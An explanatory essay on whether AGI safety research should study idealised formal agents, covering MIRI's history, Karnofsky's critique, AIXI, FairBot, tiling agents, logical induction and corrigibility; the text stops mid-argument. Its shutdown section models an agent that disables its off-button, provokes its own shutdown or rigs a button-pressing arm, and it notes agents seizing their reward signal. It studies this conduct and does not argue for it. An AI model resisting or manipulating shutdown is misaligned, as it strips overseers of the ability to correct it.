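# Does making AGI safe require research on AGI itself, or can puzzles about idealised agents help?

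## What is the dispute about, and how did it begin?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. Since the early 2000s, a small group of researchers has tried to work out in advance how such a system could be made safe. Much of their technical work consists of mathematical puzzles about idealised decision-makers, such as how a perfect reasoner should choose, or whether it could trust a successor cleverer than itself. Critics argue that these puzzles can be solved only because they leave out what makes AGI hard, and that safety research should study AGI itself. The two sides have argued for nearly two decades, though most of them agree that AGI could be catastrophic.

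Early writers called the goal *Friendliness*, meaning that an AGI would reliably act for human benefit. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. The usual word today is *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The two meanings overlap but are not the same, since a system that faithfully served a criminal would be aligned with its user but not Friendly.

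A *formal agent* is a mathematically defined decision-maker, often with unlimited computing power, that nobody needs to be able to run. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an online essay from the circle around Yudkowsky, gives an example in which you are the decision algorithm of an AI. You have access to your own source code S and to a string X that holds all your memories and sensory data, and the problem is how to choose an output string Y.

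The assumption that an agent has unlimited computing power is an *idealisation*, which means researchers know it is false of real systems but make it anyway so that they can state or solve a problem. Another is the assumption that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Physicists routinely use idealisations too, and using one is a mistake only when it removes the part of the problem that matters.

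A sub-problem *bears* on safe AGI if solving it would change how likely an actual AGI is to be safe. Suppose a cook has to feed forty guests from a home kitchen. One question the dinner raises is how many ways the guests can sit at five tables of eight. It has an exact answer, but knowing it won't help the cook get the food ready. How long the oven needs for six chickens at once is a messier question, but the dinner depends on it. Critics think the agent puzzles are like the seating question, while defenders think they are like the oven question, or at least like finding out what an oven does.

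### A theory of choice for machines that rewrite themselves

In 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Much of this research began there. The founders aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI's present chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that Yudkowsky came to think this assumption completely wrong, and that the Institute turned to making AI safe around 2003.

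Self-modification links this to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice a good one. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the Institute's staff and recorded one of their main questions, which was how to build a program that keeps rewriting its own source code while its overall goal stays constant (Karnofsky 2011). Such a program can also edit the part of itself that decides on edits. A mistake there might alter the goal, and every later version would inherit the altered goal. So the staff wanted a theory of choice that covers a program's choices about how to change itself.

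In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposed a decision theory in which the agent represents itself as a computation and takes account of other computations whose results correlate with its own. He argued that agents using the older theories would, given the option, choose to imitate this one on a large class of problems. If he was right, an AGI able to rewrite itself might not keep the theory its makers gave it, and they would want to know in advance which theory it would end up using.

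According to Bourgon, from about 2006 to 2012 the Institute mainly worked on building communities concerned with existential risk and with better reasoning. Decision theory was a smaller part of what it did, but it was central to the technical work, so sceptics focused on it.

The dispute appeared in something like its present form in a 2008 comment thread. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how he came to see that his early AI proposals would have ended in disaster, and concluded that the only safe course in such ignorance was to refuse to proceed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness "without having a concrete AGI design" would probably miss important things. He also expected the first powerful AGI to arrive before the solution did, so those who were careful would lose the race. Another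 commenter answered that there is no point in getting to a bad outcome faster, but conceded that work on AGI might supply a crucial insight for safety. Neither had evidence, since nobody had an AGI design on which to test Legg's claim.

### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Karnofsky had said that AI carries "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion (GiveWell, 2010). He doubted only that the Institute was a good use of donors' money.

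Karnofsky voiced his doubts about relevance the next year in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Institute. He compared building safety tools that early to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and thought the leading possibility was that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, so he preferred building tools that might prove premature to doing nothing.

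Karnofsky (2012) made the full case on 11 May 2012 in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He granted the Institute nearly everything it hoped for: a working AGI, a formal argument that its goals are Friendly, and a check of that argument by a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. Even then, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%, because the formal definition of safety might be wrong, or the system's model of the world might contain a flaw that shows only after the system has changed a great deal. He borrowed a comparison with cryptography, where mistakes in security proofs still turn up after decades of practice. He also wrote that complex plans usually fail when no feedback corrects them along the way.

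Karnofsky also asked why AGI had to be an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. An AGI could likewise calculate which action best serves some aim and show the calculation to a human. Karnofsky thought such a *tool* would be far safer than an *agent* that carries out the action itself. A tool that powerful could also help people think about Friendliness, so much so that earlier theory would no longer matter.

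Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the mathematics is not much easier to get right for a tool than for an agent, even if "tool" sounds safer in English. A system administrator in the same thread argued that once a script answers questions reliably, people soon let it act on its answers, because they wrote it to save human effort. This second argument counts against Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would be a tool by default, but not against his claim that a tool would be safer.

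Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals was more than 90% likely to end up looking nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. One reason was that specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI came that old theory would be useless. Another was that safety might not be a separate property from ability. He had the impression that engineers could judge the "intelligence" of Apple's assistant Siri only by how much it helped people, so a successful AGI project might build in good behaviour as it built in ability.

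Both 90% figures are judgements for which Karnofsky gave no calculation, and he said he had no tight argument for the one about catastrophe. Still, after reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, told him that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not answered clearly in writing.

When Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff in 2011, they rejected the argument that, with stakes this high, even a tiny chance of success would justify the work. Some supporters had made this argument to him, and Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he took it to be his main disagreement with most supporters. He and the Institute therefore both accepted that someone had to show that the research was credible and its approach workable.

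### MIRI's agenda of 2014

MIRI made technical research its main activity in 2013. Two of its researchers, Soares and Fallenstein, proposed an agenda for that research in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is close to the old meaning of "Friendly", and they divide the work into three challenges.

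- *Highly reliable agent designs.* How can designers create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, even in situations they never imagined? Four topics belong here: how an agent can model a world that it is itself part of, decision theory, reasoning under uncertainty about logical facts, and reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself.
- *Error tolerance.* Early systems will contain mistakes. How can designers make sure that a system helps them to correct it, when most goals give it a reason to resist?
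- *Value specification.* How can anyone specify beneficial goals formally, or build a system that learns them?

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that met four criteria. A problem had to be tractable (concrete enough for immediate progress), uncrowded, focused (so that a solution would help with aligned systems in particular and not just intelligent systems in general), and one that people could not safely delegate to an AI. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because an active community already studied it. Computer vision would fail the delegation criterion, since a capable automated engineer could improve it. Error tolerance meets that criterion, because nobody should hand the job to a system with an incentive to deceive them.

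That list has no separate entry for bearing. The closest entry is focus, where the authors admit that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound to some people like generic AI theory. They answer that a theory can be too idealised to implement and still supply the concepts for judging practical methods.

Tractability also shaped the agenda. Four of its six topics fall under reliable agent design, the challenge that Soares and Fallenstein say yields the most questions that were tractable at the time. They do not claim that it is the most dangerous one to leave unsolved, and a critic could cite this as an admission that tractability guided their choice. But nobody in 2014 had a working design for a smarter-than-human system, and they point out that most of the eventual work could not begin without one. They accepted the risk that the work they could begin might turn out to be irrelevant.

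### Deep learning and MIRI's change of course

Over the same years, the rest of the AI field moved to deep learning, which means training large neural networks on data until they perform well. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes a decision rule into the network. Its behaviour depends on millions, later billions, of numbers that training adjusts. This fitted badly with the picture of an agent that maximises a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, given to it by its designer.

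The people involved had anticipated the difficulty in October 2013, when Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Muehlhauser thought that the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that a design built for safety from the ground up would look very different. Yudkowsky had little hope of making some random AGI project safe by handing it a set of results thirty years later; he was counting on a project that had worked with great care from the start. Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale, on which safety could be added later with more technical work. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained perceptual systems whose inner workings nobody could read.

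So even Yudkowsky thought the value of the puzzles depended on who would build AGI and how. The leading AI companies today train neural networks at enormous scale, which is much closer to Muehlhauser's kluge than to a system designed from the ground up.

MIRI also changed direction, putting most of its effort into new, engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", but he was not judging the agent puzzles.

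A larger change followed in January 2024, when Malo Bourgon announced that MIRI would probably prioritise policy and communications over research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected, and in a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The public and policymakers had also proved more willing to listen. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described growing pessimism about whether humanity would solve alignment in time. By December, MIRI (2024) held that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI still does some alignment research, "though much less than before", according to a member of its communications team in a discussion under a post by Roko (2024).

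Critics can claim part of this as a concession, since Bourgon wrote that nobody had made much progress relative to what the problem requires, "including at MIRI". But he also described the field as mostly working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties", which is nearly the same criticism that MIRI had faced. One dissenter at MIRI argued in a footnote for keeping a substantial research effort, including theory that draws on the organisation's experience with agent foundations. MIRI's main stated reason for no longer putting research first was that time was running out, rather than that the research was irrelevant.

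### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says the agent puzzles "don't matter" may be making any of three claims. The claims need different evidence, and the following sections test each one.

1. *Formal puzzles are useless.* Solving them would not change how likely an AGI is to be safe. The early doubts of Karnofsky and Amodei come close to this. A single clear case in which a result about formal agents made a real system safer would refute it.
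2. *They are useful but not a priority.* Solving them would help, but the same people and money would do more good elsewhere. MIRI's position since 2024 is roughly of this kind. Here the evidence has to be comparative, and the answer can change as AGI gets closer.
3. *They are necessary but not sufficient.* Nobody could be justifiably confident in an AGI without some of this theory, though the theory alone would not make it safe. Soares and Fallenstein lean this way: they hold that aligned systems have theoretical prerequisites that misaligned ones lack, and that a reliable agent with the wrong goals is still dangerous.

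People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another. If no engineer had ever used a given theorem about formal agents, that would be a reason to give such theorems low priority today, but it would not show that they are useless, because the systems they concern do not exist yet. If a puzzle had cleared up someone's thinking about what it means for a machine to have a goal, it would have some use, but that would not show whether anyone needed it to build a safe AGI. Work can also be necessary without being a priority now, if someone can safely do it later.

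## What do puzzles about formal agents look like when worked through?

It is hard to tell whether a question can be settled by reasoning alone or needs research on real systems until you see how someone solved it. Five of the best-known puzzles concern a perfect learner, two programs that read each other's code, a machine that designs its successor, a reasoner with limited time, and an agent with an off-switch. Each has an exact set-up and a proof that relies on assumptions real machines don't meet.

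### AIXI, a perfect learner outside its world

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) asked what the most intelligent possible agent would do if it began with no knowledge of its surroundings. His answer, AIXI, combines two older theories. Decision theory specifies how an agent should act given the probability of each outcome, and Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies those probabilities when the agent doesn't know them.

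The agent and its environment take turns. At step $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can up to some last step $m$. Since it doesn't know its environment, it considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes. A program $\ell$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. The agent discards programs that conflict with its history and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest:

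$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal machine, which can run any program $q$. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print exactly these observations and rewards when given these actions. The square brackets hold the total future reward. The alternating maxima and sums mean that the agent chooses the best action at every step, averaging over the environment's possible responses.

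Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. In the 10-bit world, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the 12-bit world, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives 3. Pulling either lever would reveal which world is real, so AIXI only needs to compare the expected immediate rewards, which are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right. It therefore pulls the left lever. If it gets no reward, it rules out the 10-bit program and pulls the right lever from then on.

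AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Shane Legg, the sceptic of the 2008 comment thread, worked with Hutter to turn this average into a measure of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is by definition the upper bound of that measure. This guarantee is limited because it depends on the choice of starting weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior" that Leike and Hutter found. An agent with this prior starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary routine will bring zero reward forever, so it may never try anything else and never find out that it was wrong.

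Nobody can run AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls it more a theory or definition than an algorithm, because it is only "limit-computable". A program could print guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody could tell when they had settled. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) states that any practical system would have to approximate AIXI.

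AIXI's most obvious idealisation is unlimited computing power, but the one that troubled MIRI's researchers is the separation between the agent and its world. In the formula, actions go into the program $q$, observations and rewards come out, and nothing else passes between agent and world. Every candidate world is a computable program, but AIXI is uncomputable, so no candidate world contains AIXI. A computable approximation has much the same problem, since simulating a world that contained it would take more computation than it has.

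An agent might run on a machine whose power cable it can cut. The agent can consider worlds in which it gets no reward after cutting the cable, but none in which the cut stops its own calculation, because under the formula it chooses an action at every step up to $m$, whatever happens. It also can't learn by trial that its calculation depends on the cable, because it would make no observations after the cut.

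*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei acts on his world from outside, as a player acts on a video game, and AIXI is a good theory of agents like him. Emmy is part of her world and has to reason about it with a mind made of the same stuff. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposed a formal measure of intelligence for agents like Emmy, whose environment computes them and can modify them.

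Hutter developed AIXI to define intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein connected it to safety because they wanted to state the problem a real AGI would face, and they thought AIXI supplied a large part of that statement. To find a replacement for Solomonoff's theory that would suit an embedded agent, they asked which worlds could contain the agent, which of those worlds count as simple, and how to score the agent's performance. They call this problem *naturalized induction*. They also pointed out that an agent built to maximise a reward signal would probably seize control of the signal. Scoring the world itself avoids this, but the goal may not be defined in the same terms as the agent's world-model. For example, if someone asks for as much diamond as possible and defines diamond by its arrangement of atoms, the agent has to find those atoms in a model that may be written in terms of quantum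 physics, or in terms no human would recognise.

### FairBot and cooperation by proof

AIXI treats everything it meets as part of an environment to predict. Prediction gets harder when the environment contains another agent that is trying to predict AIXI. The standard simple example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

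In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) let the players be programs that read each other's source code before they choose. Earlier researchers had found a program that does well by cooperating with exact copies of itself and defecting against everything else. However, two versions of it that differ only in how they are written will defect against each other. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

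The alternative, *FairBot*, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, using a standard system of axioms for whole numbers called Peano arithmetic. This works because logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

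When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, because in either case each copy was right to act as it did. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 determines which outcome occurs.

Löb's theorem limits how far a proof system can establish its own trustworthiness. Peano arithmetic can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements $\varphi$ that it already proves. In symbols, writing $\Box\varphi$ for "Peano arithmetic proves $\varphi$", if Peano arithmetic proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then it proves $\varphi$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where $\varphi$ is a contradiction. In that case, $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ amounts to the statement that Peano arithmetic never proves a contradiction, so if Peano arithmetic proves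 its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence. Assume that Peano arithmetic proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and take a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $L$ has a proof, then $\varphi$". Suppose $L$ has a proof. Peano arithmetic can check that proof, so it proves both $L$ and "$L$ has a proof", which together give $\varphi$. A proof of $L$ would therefore yield a proof of $\varphi$, and by the assumption, if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true. So if $L$ has a proof, then $\varphi$. This conclusion is equivalent to $L$, and all of the reasoning can be carried out inside Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves $L$ and therefore $\varphi$.

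For two FairBots, let $A$ be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and $B$ the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of $B$, and FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of $A$. Anyone can see this from the code, so Peano arithmetic proves $\Box B \rightarrow A$ and $\Box A \rightarrow B$.
2. Put together, these give $(\Box A \wedge \Box B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$. If both statements have proofs, both FairBots cooperate.
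3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" yields a proof of each half, so $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$.
4. It follows that $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$. If "both cooperate" has a proof, then both cooperate.
5. That is the form Löb's theorem requires, with "both cooperate" as $\varphi$. So Peano arithmetic proves $A \wedge B$. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

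Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. It holds even when the two FairBots are written in different programming languages, and *Math for AI safety* reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows in an appendix that two FairBots are also in equilibrium, because a player who swaps FairBot for a program that defects against the other FairBot loses its cooperation and so gains nothing.

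A FairBot that searches through all possible proofs might never stop, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives each one a limit $k$ on its search. When two FairBots play each other with a small $k$, neither completes a proof, so both defect. Once $k$ is large enough, a bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to finish.

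FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, even though defecting would score higher. *PrudentBot* corrects this by cooperating only if it finds two proofs: that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof it uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it. It still isn't the best possible program, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that punishes exactly that program and rewards all others.

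The theorem assumes that each player gets a perfectly reliable copy of the other's code and has time for a search that may be impossibly long. Barasz and colleagues list both assumptions as artificial. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent agents will therefore cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They make no direct claim about AGI safety. The result is about decision theory, one of the topics in the 2014 agenda, and they say it shows only that a better decision theory is possible, not that one is practical.

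### The Löbian obstacle and tiling agents

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it is an obstacle when an agent has to decide whether to trust its successor. The staff Karnofsky interviewed in 2011 wanted a program that could keep rewriting itself without losing its goal. LessWrong's *tiling agents* entry describes an agent that makes a similar or slightly better version of itself, which makes another, and so on, like tiles covering a floor. The original agent needs some reason to believe that every later version will pursue the same objective.

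Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and takes an action only if a proof system $T$ proves that the action is safe. It could replace itself with a faster but otherwise identical successor, with the same rule and the same $T$, which is about as safe as an upgrade can be. To approve the replacement, the agent must prove in $T$ that whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will only carry out an action $b$ if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. To conclude that $b$ is safe, it also needs the step "if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe", or $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(b)$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. So the agent itself would have to prove beforehand that each of the successor's possible actions is safe, and an agent that could do that would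 have little use for a faster successor. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

Adding the missing step to $T$ as an axiom would make $T$ inconsistent. If $T$ proved $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every $\varphi$, including "0 = 1". A safer method uses a ladder of systems. Let $T_1$ be $T$ plus the axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true, let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that reasons in $T_{10}$ can trust a successor that reasons in $T_9$, which can trust one in $T_8$. But although the agent is meant to improve itself, each generation has a weaker proof system than its maker. After ten rewrites the agent reasons in $T$, and it can't trust a successor that also reasons in $T$.

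Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied self-improving agents in Orseau and Ring's setting, where an agent's future versions are an ordinary part of its environment. In their model, naive designs either cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites (the Löbian obstacle) or trust their successors so freely that they put off an important task forever, which Fallenstein and Soares call the *procrastination paradox*.

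To illustrate the paradox, suppose an agent must eventually press a button, but can do so on any day. On Monday, the agent reasons that Tuesday's version will act only on a proof that the button eventually gets pressed, and that whatever Tuesday's version proves is true. It concludes that the button will get pressed, so it doesn't need to press it on Monday. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so the button never gets pressed. The tiling work had thus found that an agent can trust its successors too little or too much, and that an obvious fix for one of these failures can cause the other.

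All of this assumes that the agent acts only on proofs and has an exact description of its successor's code and a formal definition of "safe". Engineers approve new software on much weaker evidence. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, nevertheless connect the work directly to safe AGI. They expect that self-improving agents may become far more intelligent than humans, and that the outcome will then depend on whether the first agent reasoned reliably about much smarter versions of itself. For a proof-based agent, one can state exactly what such reasoning would require.

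### Logical induction: beliefs as market prices

An agent that acts only on proofs has no basis for choosing when it has no proof. People can still judge how likely a claim is. A mathematician may be fairly sure of a conjecture that nobody has proved, and may become surer when someone proves a related result. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this kind of uncertainty. Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\varphi$ is true, then it follows logically from any statement at all, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone whose beliefs obey those laws must be as sure of $\varphi$ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if they haven't had time to calculate the digit.

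In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a standard for reasoning under this kind of *logical uncertainty*. They imagine a stock market with a share for every mathematical statement, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50% on day $n$, anyone may buy that share from the reasoner, or sell it to the reasoner, for 50 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another.

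A trader is a strategy that a computer can calculate in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number $n$. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible net worth, across all days and all the ways that statements not yet settled might turn out, is bounded below but not above. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the market keeps pricing "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for one large $n$ after another. A trader can sell one share at each $n$ and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 20 cents a share. If it limits how many bets it has open while it waits for the digits to be proved, its losses are bounded and its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices can't allow this, so if no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the price has to approach 10 cents. The same argument applies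 to logical relations. If the market prices "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" at 80 cents each, a trader can sell both for $1.60 and will owe at most $1, since they can't both be true. A market that kept making this mistake with new programs would lose without limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument: whenever an efficient method finds a pattern in logic, a trader can profit from it until the prices reflect the pattern.

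Garrabrant and colleagues derived a long list of guarantees from this single criterion. A logical inductor's probabilities become fully consistent in the limit. They follow patterns among mathematical statements, often long before deduction settles those statements. The inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and it comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This last property is striking given the Löbian obstacle, although it concerns only what a reasoner believes, not what a successor will do.

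"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow to use. Each day it considers a longer list of traders, pools their orders, and searches by brute force for prices at which the pool can make almost no profit. To keep each trader within its budget, it checks every combination of true and false that the theorems proved so far allow for the statements being traded. A hundred unsettled statements can have about $10^{30}$ combinations.

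The algorithm is slow, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A market that prices everything absurdly for its first million days can still meet the criterion. The algorithm also doesn't decide what is worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is part of safety research because the 2014 agenda includes logical uncertainty among the topics under reliable agent design.

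### The shutdown problem

In the other four puzzles, the agent has trouble finding out what is true or whom to trust. In the shutdown problem, the trouble comes from what the agent is maximising, though it may understand its situation perfectly well. The philosopher Thornley describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

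Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, modelled a shutdown button in three steps. The agent takes an action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a final action. If they haven't pressed it, the agent's score comes from a utility function $U_N$, the programmers' first and possibly mistaken attempt to write down what they want. If they have, it gets a payoff $c$ for shutting down and a lower one for carrying on. The agent maximises its expected score.

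Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a one-half chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can disable the button before it starts, which lowers its payoff by 1. It can also behave so alarmingly that the programmers are sure to press the button.

| Payoff $c$ for shutting down | Work normally: 5 + $c$/2 | Disable the button: 9 | Provoke a press: $c$ | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
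| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 | Disable the button |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | Work normally |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 20 | Provoke a press |

If the payoff for being switched off is below 8, the agent resists. If it is above 10, the agent tries to get itself switched off, possibly by deliberately doing harm to alarm the programmers. In between, it leaves the button alone. This range narrows as the utility lost by disabling the button shrinks. If the loss is only 0.1, the payoff has to lie between 9.8 and 10. Soares and colleagues prove both failures in general terms. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that they follow from ordinary expected-utility maximisation, without exotic assumptions about agents.

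A designer could try to set $c$ to exactly 10. But what the agent expects from carrying on will change as it works. If it wins a lottery, say, staying switched on is suddenly worth more and it has a reason to guard the button. Stuart Armstrong had suggested a remedy for a grimmer version of the problem. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person watching an AI with a finger on a detonator, and asked what would happen if the AI did not care whether the explosives went off. Soares and colleagues adapted this by adding a correction to the score that the agent gets when someone presses the button:

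$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

Here $a_1$ is the agent's first action and $U_S$ is its utility function for the case where someone presses the button. The correction subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down and adds the utility it would have expected from carrying on. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up anything merely to make a press more or less likely.

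This works to a point, but Soares and colleagues found that it creates two new problems. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra effort, and the agent has no reason to make that effort, because the correction compensates it fully whether or not the machines stop. The agent behaves in all respects as if it were certain that nobody will press the button.

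A coin toss shows the other problem. Let $U_N$ be 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same value when the arm presses the button, so the whole plan scores 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't change the odds of the coin landing tails. In a richer world, such an agent could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed.

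Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about "what would happen if" might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery, because they wanted the agent to pass its obedience on to whatever it builds and otherwise to maximise $U_N$, and they saw a conflict between the two. It is unclear how much effort the agent should spend on keeping itself stoppable. If it were willing to spend any amount, it might use up great resources checking its off-switch over and over.

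The model assumes a fixed utility function, known probabilities and only three steps. It also assumes that the programmers can already define a safe shutdown, which Soares and colleagues admit is hard, since an agent constructing a building could endanger people by stopping its machines at once. The researchers say they never expected to fit such a button to a real machine, and that the eventual theory of correctable agents will probably look nothing like theirs. Their claim about safe AGI, which also underlies the agenda's error-tolerance challenge, is that designers need to know how to build a capable system that has no reason to resist correction. They say a project that can't produce correctable agents should probably be abandoned.

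## Why study ideal agents in order to make a real AGI safe?

Critics ask how puzzles about agents that nobody plans to build could make an AGI safer. MIRI's researchers usually answer that the puzzles make people less confused. Nate Soares calls this *deconfusion* in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), and defines it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

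His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as muddled. By twenty he could think about infinity clearly, despite being a worse mathematician than they were, because Georg Cantor and others had since worked out concepts that a student can learn. Deconfusion can therefore pass from one person to another, and MIRI's plan depends on this because whoever builds AGI will probably work somewhere else.

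Soares thinks discussions of AI risk have already improved in this way. In 1998, people who are now serious thinkers on the subject still said things like "we could just unplug it". The shutdown problem shows how a puzzle can help answer such a remark. A designer who has seen the calculation knows to check whether a machine would disable its off-switch, though the calculation doesn't prove that any real machine will.

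### The argument in five steps

Soares doesn't set out the argument as premises and a conclusion. Pieced together from his 2018 post and from *MIRI's Approach* (2015), which he also wrote, the strongest version goes roughly like this:

1. An AGI will have enormous power to reach whatever goal it ends up with, and past some point nobody may be able to correct it.
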